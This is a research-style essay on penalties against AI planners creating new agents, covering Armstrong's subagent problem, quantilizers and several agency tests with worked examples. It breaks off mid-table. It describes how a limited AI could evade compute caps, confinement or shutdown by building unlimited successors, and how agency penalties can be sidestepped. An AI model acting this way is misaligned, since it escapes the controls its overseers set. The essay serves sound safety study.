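# Observer-relativity in penalties on creating new agents

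## What an agent-creation penalty is and where the observer enters

An agent-creation penalty is a proposed safeguard for planners, which are AI systems that compare plans and pick one. It lowers a plan's score in proportion to how strongly someone judges that the plan would create a new agent, roughly a system that pursues its own goals. An agent that the planner creates by carrying out its plan is a successor agent, though much of the literature calls it a "subagent".

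Setting the penalty requires an agency test, a rule that takes a description of a system and returns a verdict or score on whether it is an agent. Researchers have proposed several such tests, and their results depend on the observer, meaning the person or program applying the test. Two observers with different background knowledge or computing power can score the same machine differently without either making an error. If a planner's choice depends on the score, this difference can change which machine the planner builds.

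### Why a limited planner might build an unlimited one

Designers can cap an AI system's computing time, fit it with an off switch, or have it stop once a result is good enough. These limits apply only to that system, not to anything it builds. Armstrong (2015), in *The subagent problem is really hard*, gives the example of an AI told to achieve some result within a fixed number of computer cycles. It could comply by using a few of those cycles to create a second AI that pursues the same result without a cap. An AI could evade energy limits and confinement in the same way. For example, one that may only answer questions from inside a sealed computer could stay there while arranging for an unconfined copy of itself. Switching off the original achieves little once its successors are running, and even an AI with a motive to shut itself down may have no reason to shut down its successors.

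Armstrong adds that a satisficer can satisfice by creating a maximizer. A maximizer picks the plan with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are by its own measure. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the longer argument. Because a satisficer sometimes accepts a plan that is not the best available, replacing it with a maximizer of a given utility function never lowers expected utility by that function. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold can therefore turn itself into a maximizer instead and leave the strategy to the maximizer. For a system that can rewrite its own code, this may be much easier.

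A commenter on the post gave a numerical example. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers 9 and then, if it turns those down, 10. A satisficer that wins takes the 9, so before the toss it can expect ½·8 + ½·9 = 8.5, which is below the threshold. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and can expect ½·8 + ½·10 = 9, so the satisficer can meet its threshold by becoming a maximizer.

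Other commenters objected that this all depends on the definition. If the utility function goes flat at 9 paperclips, the system gains nothing from a tenth, and so nothing from the change. Armstrong replied that such a system is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. A bound also doesn't guarantee restraint. The wiki page *Mild optimization* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, gives the example of an AI that gets utility 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and it can keep using resources to raise the probability further.

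A better objection is that a satisficer with two acceptable plans has no rule for choosing between them. This seems right, and it weakens the claim in Armstrong's title, because a satisficer need not *want* to become a maximizer. But the satisficing rule doesn't count against a plan that ends in a maximizer, and such plans may be easy to find. One commenter thought the usual danger was a maximizing "minion" rather than self-modification. The satisficer would build the minion to gather resources, and the minion would carry on unsupervised after the satisficer had what it needed.

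### Quantilizers

Mild optimization, or soft optimization, means choosing plans that are good enough or ordinary enough instead of the highest-scoring one. Satisficing is the obvious candidate, but LessWrong describes it as not reflectively stable, because a satisficer can approve of building a maximizer just as well as another satisficer.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a form of mild optimization that might avoid this. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability, usually the probability that a trusted human would choose it. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and samples one of the remaining plans in proportion to their probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, samples from the top 10 percent. Carey (2019)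 explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the system imitates humans when *q* = 1 and becomes a maximizer over the plans humans might choose at all as *q* shrinks toward 0.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the idea more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. But a similar method, *KL regularization*, is in everyday use. It discourages a model in training from drifting too far from a trusted pattern of behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes the two approaches as closely related and names ChatGPT as the most prominent example of KL regularization.

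MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, addresses the successor problem. Although maximizing can be an excellent way to satisfice, it is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize, because a quantilizer can make any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under that distribution, the quantilizer will seldom do it, even where delegation would score very well.

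The reply depends on its premise, which looks weaker now than it did in 2015 because handing work to new AI agents has become routine. *OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit in which a language model creates sub-agents in the middle of a task. The parent calls an agent-creation tool and supplies a model name, instructions, a set of tools, a description and a starting memory. The software builds the new agent and adds it to a pool, and the new agent can create further agents. A base distribution that reflected the habits of people who work this way would contain many plans with successor agents. Most would be harmless, but creating an agent would no longer make a plan unusual. A designer who still wants the planner to avoid dangerous successors has to specify that separately.

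### Writing the penalty down

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that the 2015 paper that introduced the word "corrigible" for an AI that accepts correction already called for any new agents the AI creates to be corrigible. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives the AI a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The formal definition assumes a set of actions that create agents without this property. Once a designer has this set, discouraging the actions in it is fairly simple. An agency test determines which actions belong in the set.

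Counting new agents is sometimes easy. In a toolkit like OpenSage, every official creation passes through one tool, so a counter on that tool would be enough. *EffGen* (2026), a framework that lets small language models work as agents, already has a crude cap. Before a parent spawns sub-agents, the program checks the parent's depth in the chain of delegation, and a parent at the maximum depth does the work itself. Agents that nobody has labelled are harder to count. OpenSage also lets the model write its own tools and leave them running in the background. Most people would consider a tool that kept pursuing some goal in a loop to be a successor agent, but the counter would never register it.

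No standard formula for the penalty exists in the literature. A simple version is:

**score(plan) = E_M[U | plan] − λ·E_M[a_F | plan]**

The first term, U, is the plan's expected utility. Calculating an expectation requires a world model, which predicts what a plan will lead to. The scoring model M is the world model used to set the penalty, and it may or may not be the planner's own. In the second term, a_F is the agency score, a number between 0 and 1 that the agency test assigns to whatever the plan leaves behind. The subscript F stands for the frame, the choices somebody has to make before the test can run. The weight λ (lambda) is the amount of utility a plan loses for creating something that is certainly an agent. At λ = 0 there is no penalty. At a very high λ the planner will avoid creating anything that M and F together class as an agent, which might rule out hiring an employee. A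 maximizer would pick the plan with the highest overall score, and a quantilizer could use the same score to rank the plans in its base distribution.

### Three plans for a greenhouse

Suppose a planner has to keep a greenhouse near 20 °C through the winter. Plan A runs the heater on a timer. Plan B installs a thermostat, which turns the heater on when the air is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Plan C installs a controller that does the same but relearns its rule every night from the day's readings. The observer affects the penalty on these plans through the prediction of what each plan produces, the frame, and the criterion for preferring an "agent" description to a mechanical one.

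The agency test can score only what M predicts. A coarse world model may represent plan C's controller as a box that sends on and off signals, which leaves little for any test to detect. A finer model may predict that by January the controller will have learned, without being instructed, to start heating before a frost. Both models can predict the average temperature correctly and still give the test very different behavior to score.

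Even a perfect forecast covers the whole greenhouse, and somebody still has to decide which part of it is the candidate agent. It could be the controller alone, the controller with its heater and thermometer, or the entire building with the gardener who tends it. Armstrong thinks it almost impossible to define a subagent, and most of his examples involve the difficulty of deciding where a system begins and ends. He asks whether a corporation is a subagent, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents one of the best-developed tests for agency, but avoids this difficulty by assuming a clearly identified system at the outset.

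The frame also determines which variables the observer records and what counts as a goal or as adaptation. If the observer records only the temperature and the state of the heater, minute by minute, plans B and C may look nearly the same. If the observer also records the rule that the controller follows each day, the record shows one rule all winter under B and a new rule every morning under C.

The yardstick draws on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the physical stance toward a system means predicting its behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of nature. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Between the two is the design stance, which means predicting that a thing will behave as designed. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, held that a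 thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. The same chess computer can be a rational opponent to the person playing it, a program to the person redesigning it and a physical object to the person repairing it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, held that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then predicts is an objective matter. He therefore resisted the conclusion that agency depends only on the observer, even when the observers were imagined Martians who could predict people from physics alone.

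Orseau and colleagues recast the contrast as one between agents, which an observer describes by the function they optimize, and devices, which an observer describes directly by how their inputs map to outputs. They say this choice is observer-relative. It depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each stance.

### Why people can disagree about plans B and C

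Plan A is an easy case. Saying that the timer "wants" the heater on at six in the morning fits its behavior but predicts nothing the observer did not already know. Dennett makes this point with his example of a lectern that supposedly desires to stay where it is.

The thermostat in plan B is harder to score. "If it is below 20, start heating" describes a device, and "keep the temperature close to 20" describes an agent. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. For Dennett, talking about what the thermostat wants helps people with little mechanical aptitude, but an engineer can do without it. That is a reason to score plan B at or near zero. An argument on LessWrong supports a higher score. A thermostat pushes part of its surroundings toward a particular temperature, and if that does not count as added optimization,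 a planner could add much more of it without ever building a full subagent.

The observers have more to disagree about with plan C. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, compares the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. He doubts that a physiological account would reveal anything that these behaviours share and the animal's other behaviours lack. Describing the animal as seeking food does unite them. By this standard plan C has a fair claim to agency, because the controller may follow ninety different rules over ninety nights, and what they share is that they keep the greenhouse near 20 °C. The engineer who wrote the learning procedure can answer that the rules have a common mechanical source, a page of code. But that code includes an instruction to reduce the deviation from 20 °C. The two observers would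 disagree about whether a description that includes this instruction is still purely mechanical, and more data about the greenhouse would not settle the question.

A different standard, how richly a device is connected to its surroundings, puts B and C close together. Dennett imagines enriching a thermostat step by step, giving it a way to see shivering occupants, some facts about geography and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job, such as regulating the water in a tank. Dennett is asking when a device has beliefs about *this* room, which is not quite the same as asking whether it is an agent, but an observer could reasonably take such rich connections as a mark of agency. Plan C adds no such connections. Its controller has one thermometer and one heater, like the thermostat, and might be easier to move to the water tank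 because it could learn the new job overnight.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the disagreement affects the planner's choice. The timer, thermostat and controller plans have expected utilities of 70, 85 and 90, and the penalty weight λ is 20. The engineer gives the three devices agency scores of 0, 0 and 0.1. An auditor who has watched similar equipment for a whole season gives them 0, 0.5 and 0.9.

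| Plan | Expected utility | Score, engineer's test | Score, auditor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: timer | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B: thermostat | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| C: relearning controller | 90 | 88 | 72 |

A maximizing planner installs the relearning controller if the engineer's test sets the penalty and the thermostat if the auditor's does, although the two observers agree on every expected utility and on the penalty weight. The choices still differ if the weight is doubled to 40. Under the engineer's test, the timer, thermostat and controller then score 70, 85 and 86, so the planner still installs the controller. Under the auditor's test, they score 70, 65 and 54, so the planner chooses the timer.

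## Tests that compare a goal-based description with a mechanical one

The engineer and the auditor in the greenhouse example chose their agency scores by judgement. The agents-and-devices test of Orseau and colleagues instead calculates a score from a record of what a system does. The observer compares how well a set of mechanical descriptions and a set of goals each predict the record, then converts the comparison into a probability that the system is an agent. A designer could use this probability as the agency score a_F in the penalty. Because every step is explicit, we can work out how much of the penalty comes from the observer.

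### From behavior to a probability

The test treats a system as something that receives an input x and returns an output y at each time step. A device is any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability to each possible next output. The observer doesn't know which device might be at work, and therefore considers many at once. Each device d gets a prior weight w_d, the weights add up to 1, and the observer averages the devices' predictions:

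**M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)**

M_d is the probability that the whole collection of devices gave to the outputs that actually occurred.

The other half of the test starts from goals. For each goal, written as a utility function u, the observer works out the best action at every step, which takes a model of the system's environment. An agent with that goal chooses a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, so the test allows for agents that make mistakes. The observer doesn't know ε either and averages over all values from 0 to 1. This gives a prediction π_u for each goal, and a second mixture combines the goals:

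**M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)**

Finally, the observer gives "device" and "agent" a prior probability of ½ each and applies Bayes' rule. The halves cancel:

**P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)**

A system can score highly even if nothing inside it plans ahead. Orseau and colleagues cite AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that can pick a strong Go move directly from the board position. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. The mechanical description works better for a falling stone, because Newtonian physics directly predicts its parabolic path, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows that path.

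### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues tried the test in a gridworld, a small maze of square cells. A triangle could move in four directions, and four colored balloons sat at fixed positions. The experimenters steered the triangle along chosen paths and scored each one. The goal mixture gave equal weight to four goals, one for each balloon.

A device in this world chooses its move based on what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colors) and which way the triangle last moved. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 10¹⁴, deterministic devices. The device mixture also covers noisy versions of them. In effect, it learns the probability of each move separately for each situation. The first time a situation occurs, it gives every move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle always makes the same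 move there, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

Each result is a negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a mixture gave to the path, with the sign reversed. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means one mixture gave the path about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

| Path | Device mixture | Goal mixture | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
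| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The first two results are what most people would expect. Circling consists of a few repeated habits, and treating a balloon as the goal doesn't explain it. On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps where 36 were enough, but the test still classed it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon on this route makes up for the wasted moves.

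On the random path, both mixtures did slightly worse than guessing each of the 100 moves with probability 1/4, which gives a negative log likelihood of 138.63. The score of 0.08 means only that the device mixture did less badly than the other. A penalty based on this test would be very small for a system that the observer cannot explain in either way, because the formula has no third category for "don't know".

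These demonstrations are small, and Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that the test has no track record outside small gridworlds. The design also gives the goal mixture one advantage, because the observer uses the full map to calculate the best route to each balloon, while a device can react only to the cell in front of it. Some of the goal mixture's lead on the straight path may come from having the map.

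### Two observers, one path

Only the difference between the two negative log likelihoods matters to the result. Writing L_d for the device mixture's and L_g for the goal mixture's:

**P(agent) = 1 / (1 + e^(L_g − L_d))**

On the straight path, L_d is 18.16 and L_g is 11.31, so the published observer's probability is about 0.999. With a penalty weight λ of 10, a plan that leaves this triangle behind loses 9.99 points.

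A second observer might have the same four goals but a better device model, perhaps from servicing similar machines and learning their usual routes. If the better model lowers L_d to 8.0, the probability of an agent falls to about 0.035 and the penalty to 0.35 points. The triangle's moves are the same, but as in the greenhouse example, a difference of this size can change which plan the planner picks.

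Less than 15 bits of knowledge is enough to produce the change from 18.16 to 8.0. That is a small amount, about as much information as it takes to pick one item from a list of 26,000. Ten bits would be enough to bring the two descriptions level.

The penalty also depends on the equal priors. Most things that a plan leaves behind are not agents, so an observer might reasonably start with a prior of one in a thousand instead of one half. With the published likelihoods, the straight-moving triangle would then have a probability of about 0.49 of being an agent, and the penalty would be 4.9 points.

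The list of goals also affects the result. The goal mixture scores well partly because the list has only four goals, so its prior already gives the right balloon a weight of 1/4. If the observer considered 10,000 equally likely goals, and none of the additional ones predicted the path, L_g would rise to about 19.1 and P(agent) would drop to 0.27. There is no obvious limit to how many goals the list should include. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They see no general way to separate a goal from a more finely specified version of it.

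More knowledge can also raise the score. In another gridworld trial, the triangle headed toward one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The device mixture scored 64.49 on this path. A goal mixture in which each agent keeps one goal scored 92.14, because the path is a very poor route to any single balloon. An observer with these two models would put the probability that the triangle is an agent at about one in a trillion.

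Orseau and colleagues then allowed for agents that change goals, using a switching prior that assigns a probability of 1/(t + 1) to a change at step t. For an agent that never switches, this adds little to the score, at most ln(t + 1), or about 4.6 after 100 steps. With this prior, the goal mixture scored 30.30 and the probability of an agent became practically 1. Allowing for goal changes therefore raises the observer's penalty from zero to the full 10 points.

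So whether extra knowledge raises or lowers the penalty depends on which of the observer's two models it improves. There is a general argument that the device model eventually predicts as well as the goal-based one, so the two effects would not roughly cancel.

### Why the charge falls as the scoring model improves

The argument concerns an ideal observer with unlimited computing power who considers every device that a computer program can describe. The usual way to weight these hypotheses is the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. If one of the programs describes the system correctly, the weighted mixture of programs soon predicts almost as well as that program alone.

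Some of these programs are planners. Such a program contains a planning routine and a model of the environment, followed by a description of a goal u, and it outputs whatever an agent with that goal would do. It is formally a device because it maps inputs to outputs. Orseau and colleagues call the planning routine and environment model, which together are c bits long, an interpreter. They observe that describing an agent as a device takes at most c bits more than describing it by its goal.

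The limit on the score follows in two lines. If the goals also have weights of 2^−ℓ(u), then for every goal there is a device that makes the same predictions with at least 2^−c times the weight. Therefore M_d is at least 2^−c · M_g, and

**P(agent) ≤ 1 / (1 + 2^−c)**

However long the observer watches, the evidence for agency can never exceed c bits.

This hardly matters for an observer who knows nothing about planning, because a planning routine written from scratch might take thousands of bits, and the limit is already 0.999 at c = 10. But c is the additional length the observer needs, so it shrinks with experience. An observer who has already modeled a thousand AI agents can describe the next one by referring back to them. The limit is 0.89 at c = 3 and 0.67 at c = 1. As c approaches 0, the limit approaches one half, and with λ = 10 the largest possible charge would then be 5 points.

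This is an upper limit, and the actual charge can be much lower. Real systems make particular mistakes, which a detailed device model can predict but a goal with a general error rate cannot. The extreme case is a deterministic successor whose code the observer has read. The observer can then predict its behavior exactly, so L_d is 0. If L_g stays at 11.31, the probability that the successor is an agent is about 0.00001 and the charge is 0.0001 points. A planner that designs its own successor would be in this position if its world model were also the scoring model.

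If the observer also knows the successor's goal, and the successor never makes a mistake, L_g goes to 0 as well. Both descriptions are then perfect, so the result is one half, the observer's prior.

The test is working correctly here. It measures how much an observer gains by thinking in terms of goals, and an observer who knows the whole mechanism gains nothing. But a successor does not become less dangerous when the scoring model describes its mechanism more accurately, so a penalty needs a different measure. If the penalty were based on this test, improving the scoring model would tend to produce plans that create a dangerous successor with little or no penalty.

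Raising λ would not fix this. λ would have to be about 800,000 to penalize the successor whose code the observer has read by 9.99 points. Any harmless gadget that the scoring model predicted less accurately could then receive a penalty of hundreds of thousands of points.

The size of c also depends on the programming language in which the observer measures length. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the related problem of inferring what people want from what they do. They note that description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A designer could keep the penalty high for longer by picking a language in which planners have long descriptions, but the reason would be unrelated to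 the successor.

### Taking computing time into account

Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the Solomonoff prior with a speed prior, which also counts the time a program takes to run. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analyzes two versions. The version the paper introduces gives a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps a weight of 2^−ℓ / t. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original, from 2002, amounts to a weight of 2^−2ℓ / t, up to a constant factor. In both versions, all behavior that takes more than t steps to compute has a combined prior probability of at most about 1/t.

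Planning time now counts against the mechanical description of a device that plans, but the computation needed to find the best actions still doesn't count against the goal mixture. Under the first version, the limit on the evidence rises from c bits to c + log₂ t bits. A device that chooses its route by trying every sequence of 20 moves in four directions has about 10¹² sequences to try, which adds 40 bits. This helps a penalty, because a successor that does a lot of computing can score as an agent even when the observer fully understands how planners work.

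The amount still depends on what the observer knows. In a maze of 100 cells, a better algorithm can find the best route by working backwards from the balloon in about 8,000 operations, which adds only 13 bits. An ideal observer would have both algorithms in the mixture from the start, but a real observer may not have discovered the better one.

Computing power matters separately from priors and data. The Solomonoff prior is incomputable, and Filan and colleagues show that neither speed prior is computable in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical calculation. Real observers have to approximate by running as many programs as their computing power allows and adding up the ones that fit the record. Every fitting program they find adds something to M_d, so a longer search can only improve the device score. A longer search for goals does the same for M_g. Two observers with the same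 prior and record can therefore disagree because one stopped searching earlier.

The speed prior introduces a new problem, as Orseau and colleagues themselves point out. If running time counts against devices but not agents, almost anything may look like an agent, because any device can be redescribed as an agent with a contrived goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to do this for any rule of behavior. They define a reward of 1 for doing what the rule prescribes and 0 for anything else, so a system that always maximizes its immediate reward follows the rule exactly.

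As a remedy, Orseau and colleagues propose lowering the prior weight of each goal from 2^−ℓ(u) to 2^−2ℓ(u), which doubles the bits counted for that goal. In the gridworld example, a device's table of 24 situations with four possible moves in each takes 48 bits to write down. Ignoring small constants, a goal that copies the table also takes 48 bits. Without the adjustment, the goal's total would be log₂ t bits lower than the device's total of 48 + log₂ t. With the adjustment, the goal's total rises to 96 bits, so the device's is much lower. "Reach the magenta balloon" takes only 2 bits to pick out from a list of four, so doubling that number makes little difference.

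This calculation uses the first version of the speed prior. Schmidhuber's version already doubles the length of devices, so the device would come to 96 + log₂ t bits and the copied goal would still be favored. Orseau and colleagues cite both versions and offer the adjustment only as an example, so it is hard to say how much weight they would give it.

The adjustment also counts against goals that are real but complicated. If a successor's goal takes 1,000 bits to describe, the successor would need another 1,000 bits of evidence to score as an agent. Its behavior would probably provide that evidence if it operated for long enough, but a penalty on plans has to rely on a forecast, which may cover only a short period.

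Orseau and colleagues also mention, but do not develop, a prior that depends more explicitly on the observer, for instance on the observer's computing limits and background knowledge. Such a prior would describe real observers more accurately, but whoever set the penalty would have to specify whose limits and knowledge to use.

### Comparing goals with chance instead

One response to the catching-up problem is to drop the device model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than uniform random guessing. For each goal, the observer considers agents at every level of competence, finds the one that predicts the actions best, and subtracts the random guess's score from that agent's score.

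Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting agent has an average log likelihood of −0.50 per choice. The mouse's score is 0.19, the difference between this and the −0.69 for a coin toss. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The calculation uses no device model, so better mechanical knowledge doesn't change the score. The same kind of comparison gives sensible results on the gridworld paths. Guessing the circling path's 25 moves gives a negative log likelihood of 34.66, which is better than the goal mixture's 37.48, so circling provides no evidence of a goal. Guessing the slow route's 66 moves gives 91.50, much worse than the goal mixture's 72.04. An observer who knew the triangle's usual routes would get the same results.

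But the comparison with chance ignores whether a short mechanical rule would have predicted the behavior equally well. A simple reflex that turns toward the smell of cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that thinks before turning. The thermostat in the greenhouse would probably score high for the same reason. The score also still depends partly on the observer. To compute it, MacDermott and colleagues need to run different policies in the system's environment, and a successor that exists only in a plan has no environment except the one that the scoring model simulates.

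Xu and Rivera also use random behavior as the baseline, but keep the form of a Bayesian comparison. They take the probability of getting a given policy by picking a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it, and divide this by the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. A variant uses sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states and should favor policies that look further ahead. They estimate the ratio by training a classifier on examples of policies picked in each way.

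In random environments with 10 states and four actions, the most informative feature was whether a policy took actions that left it in the same state. Policies the classifier rated as goal-directed took such actions less often. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems, using a training signal from either one random token in each text or every token. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of model by their internal activations, even on a second dataset.

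It is less clear that this last experiment measures goals. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that it assumes something about what goals are, namely that sparse training corresponds to goal-directedness. The ratio also depends on what the observer means by a "random" reward function, so the observer still has to choose a prior, but in a different part of the test.

### Rocks and single choices

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compare "agent" and "device" as rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) instead regard a mechanical description and a description in terms of goals and beliefs as two explanations of the same behavior, which can both be correct. Every system has at least a trivial description in terms of goals and beliefs. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they doubt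 that a method which presupposes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents can tell the two apart, even in principle.

This seems right about what the probability means, and Orseau and colleagues might agree, since they too say that every physical system can be described either way. Their number is better read as a measure of how well one description works compared with the other for a particular observer. A designer can still use it in a penalty, but the penalty would not be based on an expected number of new agents.

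*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two more practical objections. One is that the agents-and-devices test may class a system as an agent when it is optimal only by accident, because the test is based only on what the system actually does. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its behavior is then ideal for reducing the flow of water, so the test may class it as an agent.

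The gridworld formulas suggest that this can happen. Suppose the rock has four possible outputs, one of which is staying put, and that "block the pipe" is one of four goals. After the rock has stayed put for 100 steps, the goal mixture has a negative log likelihood of 6.0. The device mixture has 12.1, because it had to learn from experience that the rock never moves. P(agent) is therefore 0.998. If the observer had started with a weight of 1/10 on the rule "it never moves", P(agent) would have been about 0.02. Most people have such a rule for rocks, but a scoring model may lack one for an unfamiliar machine.

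The other objection is that the test distinguishes poorly between agents and devices when a system has few possible behaviors. If a successor will make a single choice between two options, a device model that gives each option a probability of ½ is already close to the best possible prediction, so even an observer who was certain of the successor's goal and competence could not get P(agent) above 2/3. The score would be the same whether the choice was about a greenhouse window or the gates of a dam. Kenton and colleagues propose to look instead at whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock fails this condition, but even a system with a single choice can meet it.

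## Causal tests and the choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the available information. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit meets the definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

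The definition comes with an experimental procedure. An observer changes how one part of the world works, watches how other parts respond, and infers where the decisions are and what they aim at. Unlike the agents-and-devices test, the procedure needs no weighted lists of goals and devices, so observers cannot disagree about those weights, though they can still disagree about which variables to include. The abstract was qualified on this point when the work appeared in a journal in 2023. As Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) put it in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the procedure finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

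### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse makes a choice, D, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse reaches the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

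A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that goes left gets it with probability 0.30. But going right is weak evidence of agency, because a clockwork mouse that always went right would get the cheese just as often.

To separate the two cases, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable, which determines how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese distribution q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

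The observer can now intervene at two levels. Lifting the mouse onto the left square in one trial changes X but leaves p alone, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Changing p or q is a mechanism intervention. The observer keeps the change in place over many trials, so that the mouse can learn about it, and then records the decision rule it settles on. The chances of getting the cheese under four settings are as follows:

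| Slipperiness p | Cheese on the right q | Going right | Going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In the third row, the mouse goes left because it will probably slip to the right. The clockwork mouse goes right in all four rows.

The observer draws an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first alters the second while everything else stays fixed. For the real mouse, this gives arrows from both the slipperiness and the cheese distribution to the decision rule.

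The next step is to find which of these things the mouse cares about for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds to W's after the observer cuts W off from its effects, and stops responding once the observer cuts V off from V's effects.

The observer tests the arrow from the slipperiness by cutting the mouse's position off from the cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. Both directions are then equally good, so the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice. The arrow is not terminal, because the position was only a means of getting cheese. The arrow from the cheese distribution passes the first condition because U has no effects to cut. It passes the second because, if the mouse's choice no longer influences its position, the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is.

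The procedure then labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. D is a decision, U is a utility and X is neither. If terminal arrows connect several decisions and utilities, the procedure assigns them all to the same agent. The clockwork mouse has no arrows into its decision rule, so the procedure finds no agent.

### What the correctness proof assumes

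Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true structure of a system under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions influence its own utilities, and these links never join the decisions of two different agents into one group.
- After any mechanism intervention, every agent maximizes its expected utility, taking into account what the other agents do.
- An agent with several equally good decision rules always picks the same one, so it never changes its behavior for no reason.
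- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- The observer can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions. Even then, changes in a measured variable must matter enough to the agent to affect its policy.

The first assumption causes a problem for an agent-creation penalty. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which a human and a robot share one utility, and the robot must infer the human's preferences from the human's choices. The procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. A planner that builds a successor with its own goal creates the same structure, since both make decisions that serve one utility. An observer who counted agents before and after the plan would count one each time and apply no penalty. Armstrong's uncapped copy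 of a capped AI would be a successor of this kind. Counting new decisions instead would penalize creating the successor, but the size of the penalty would depend on how finely the observer divided the successor's behavior into decisions.

The procedure can also miss an agent. In another example, an agent's choice has no direct effect on its own utility, which depends on what a second agent does. The first agent's decision rule still affects its utility, because the second agent adapts to that rule, but the procedure classes the first agent's decision as an ordinary chance event. A successor that got its way only through threats and promises might have roughly this structure.

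### Variables left out

Whether a variable is a decision depends on what else the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that somebody builds from it, and whether its readings are correct. Three observers who each include different variables get different results:

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
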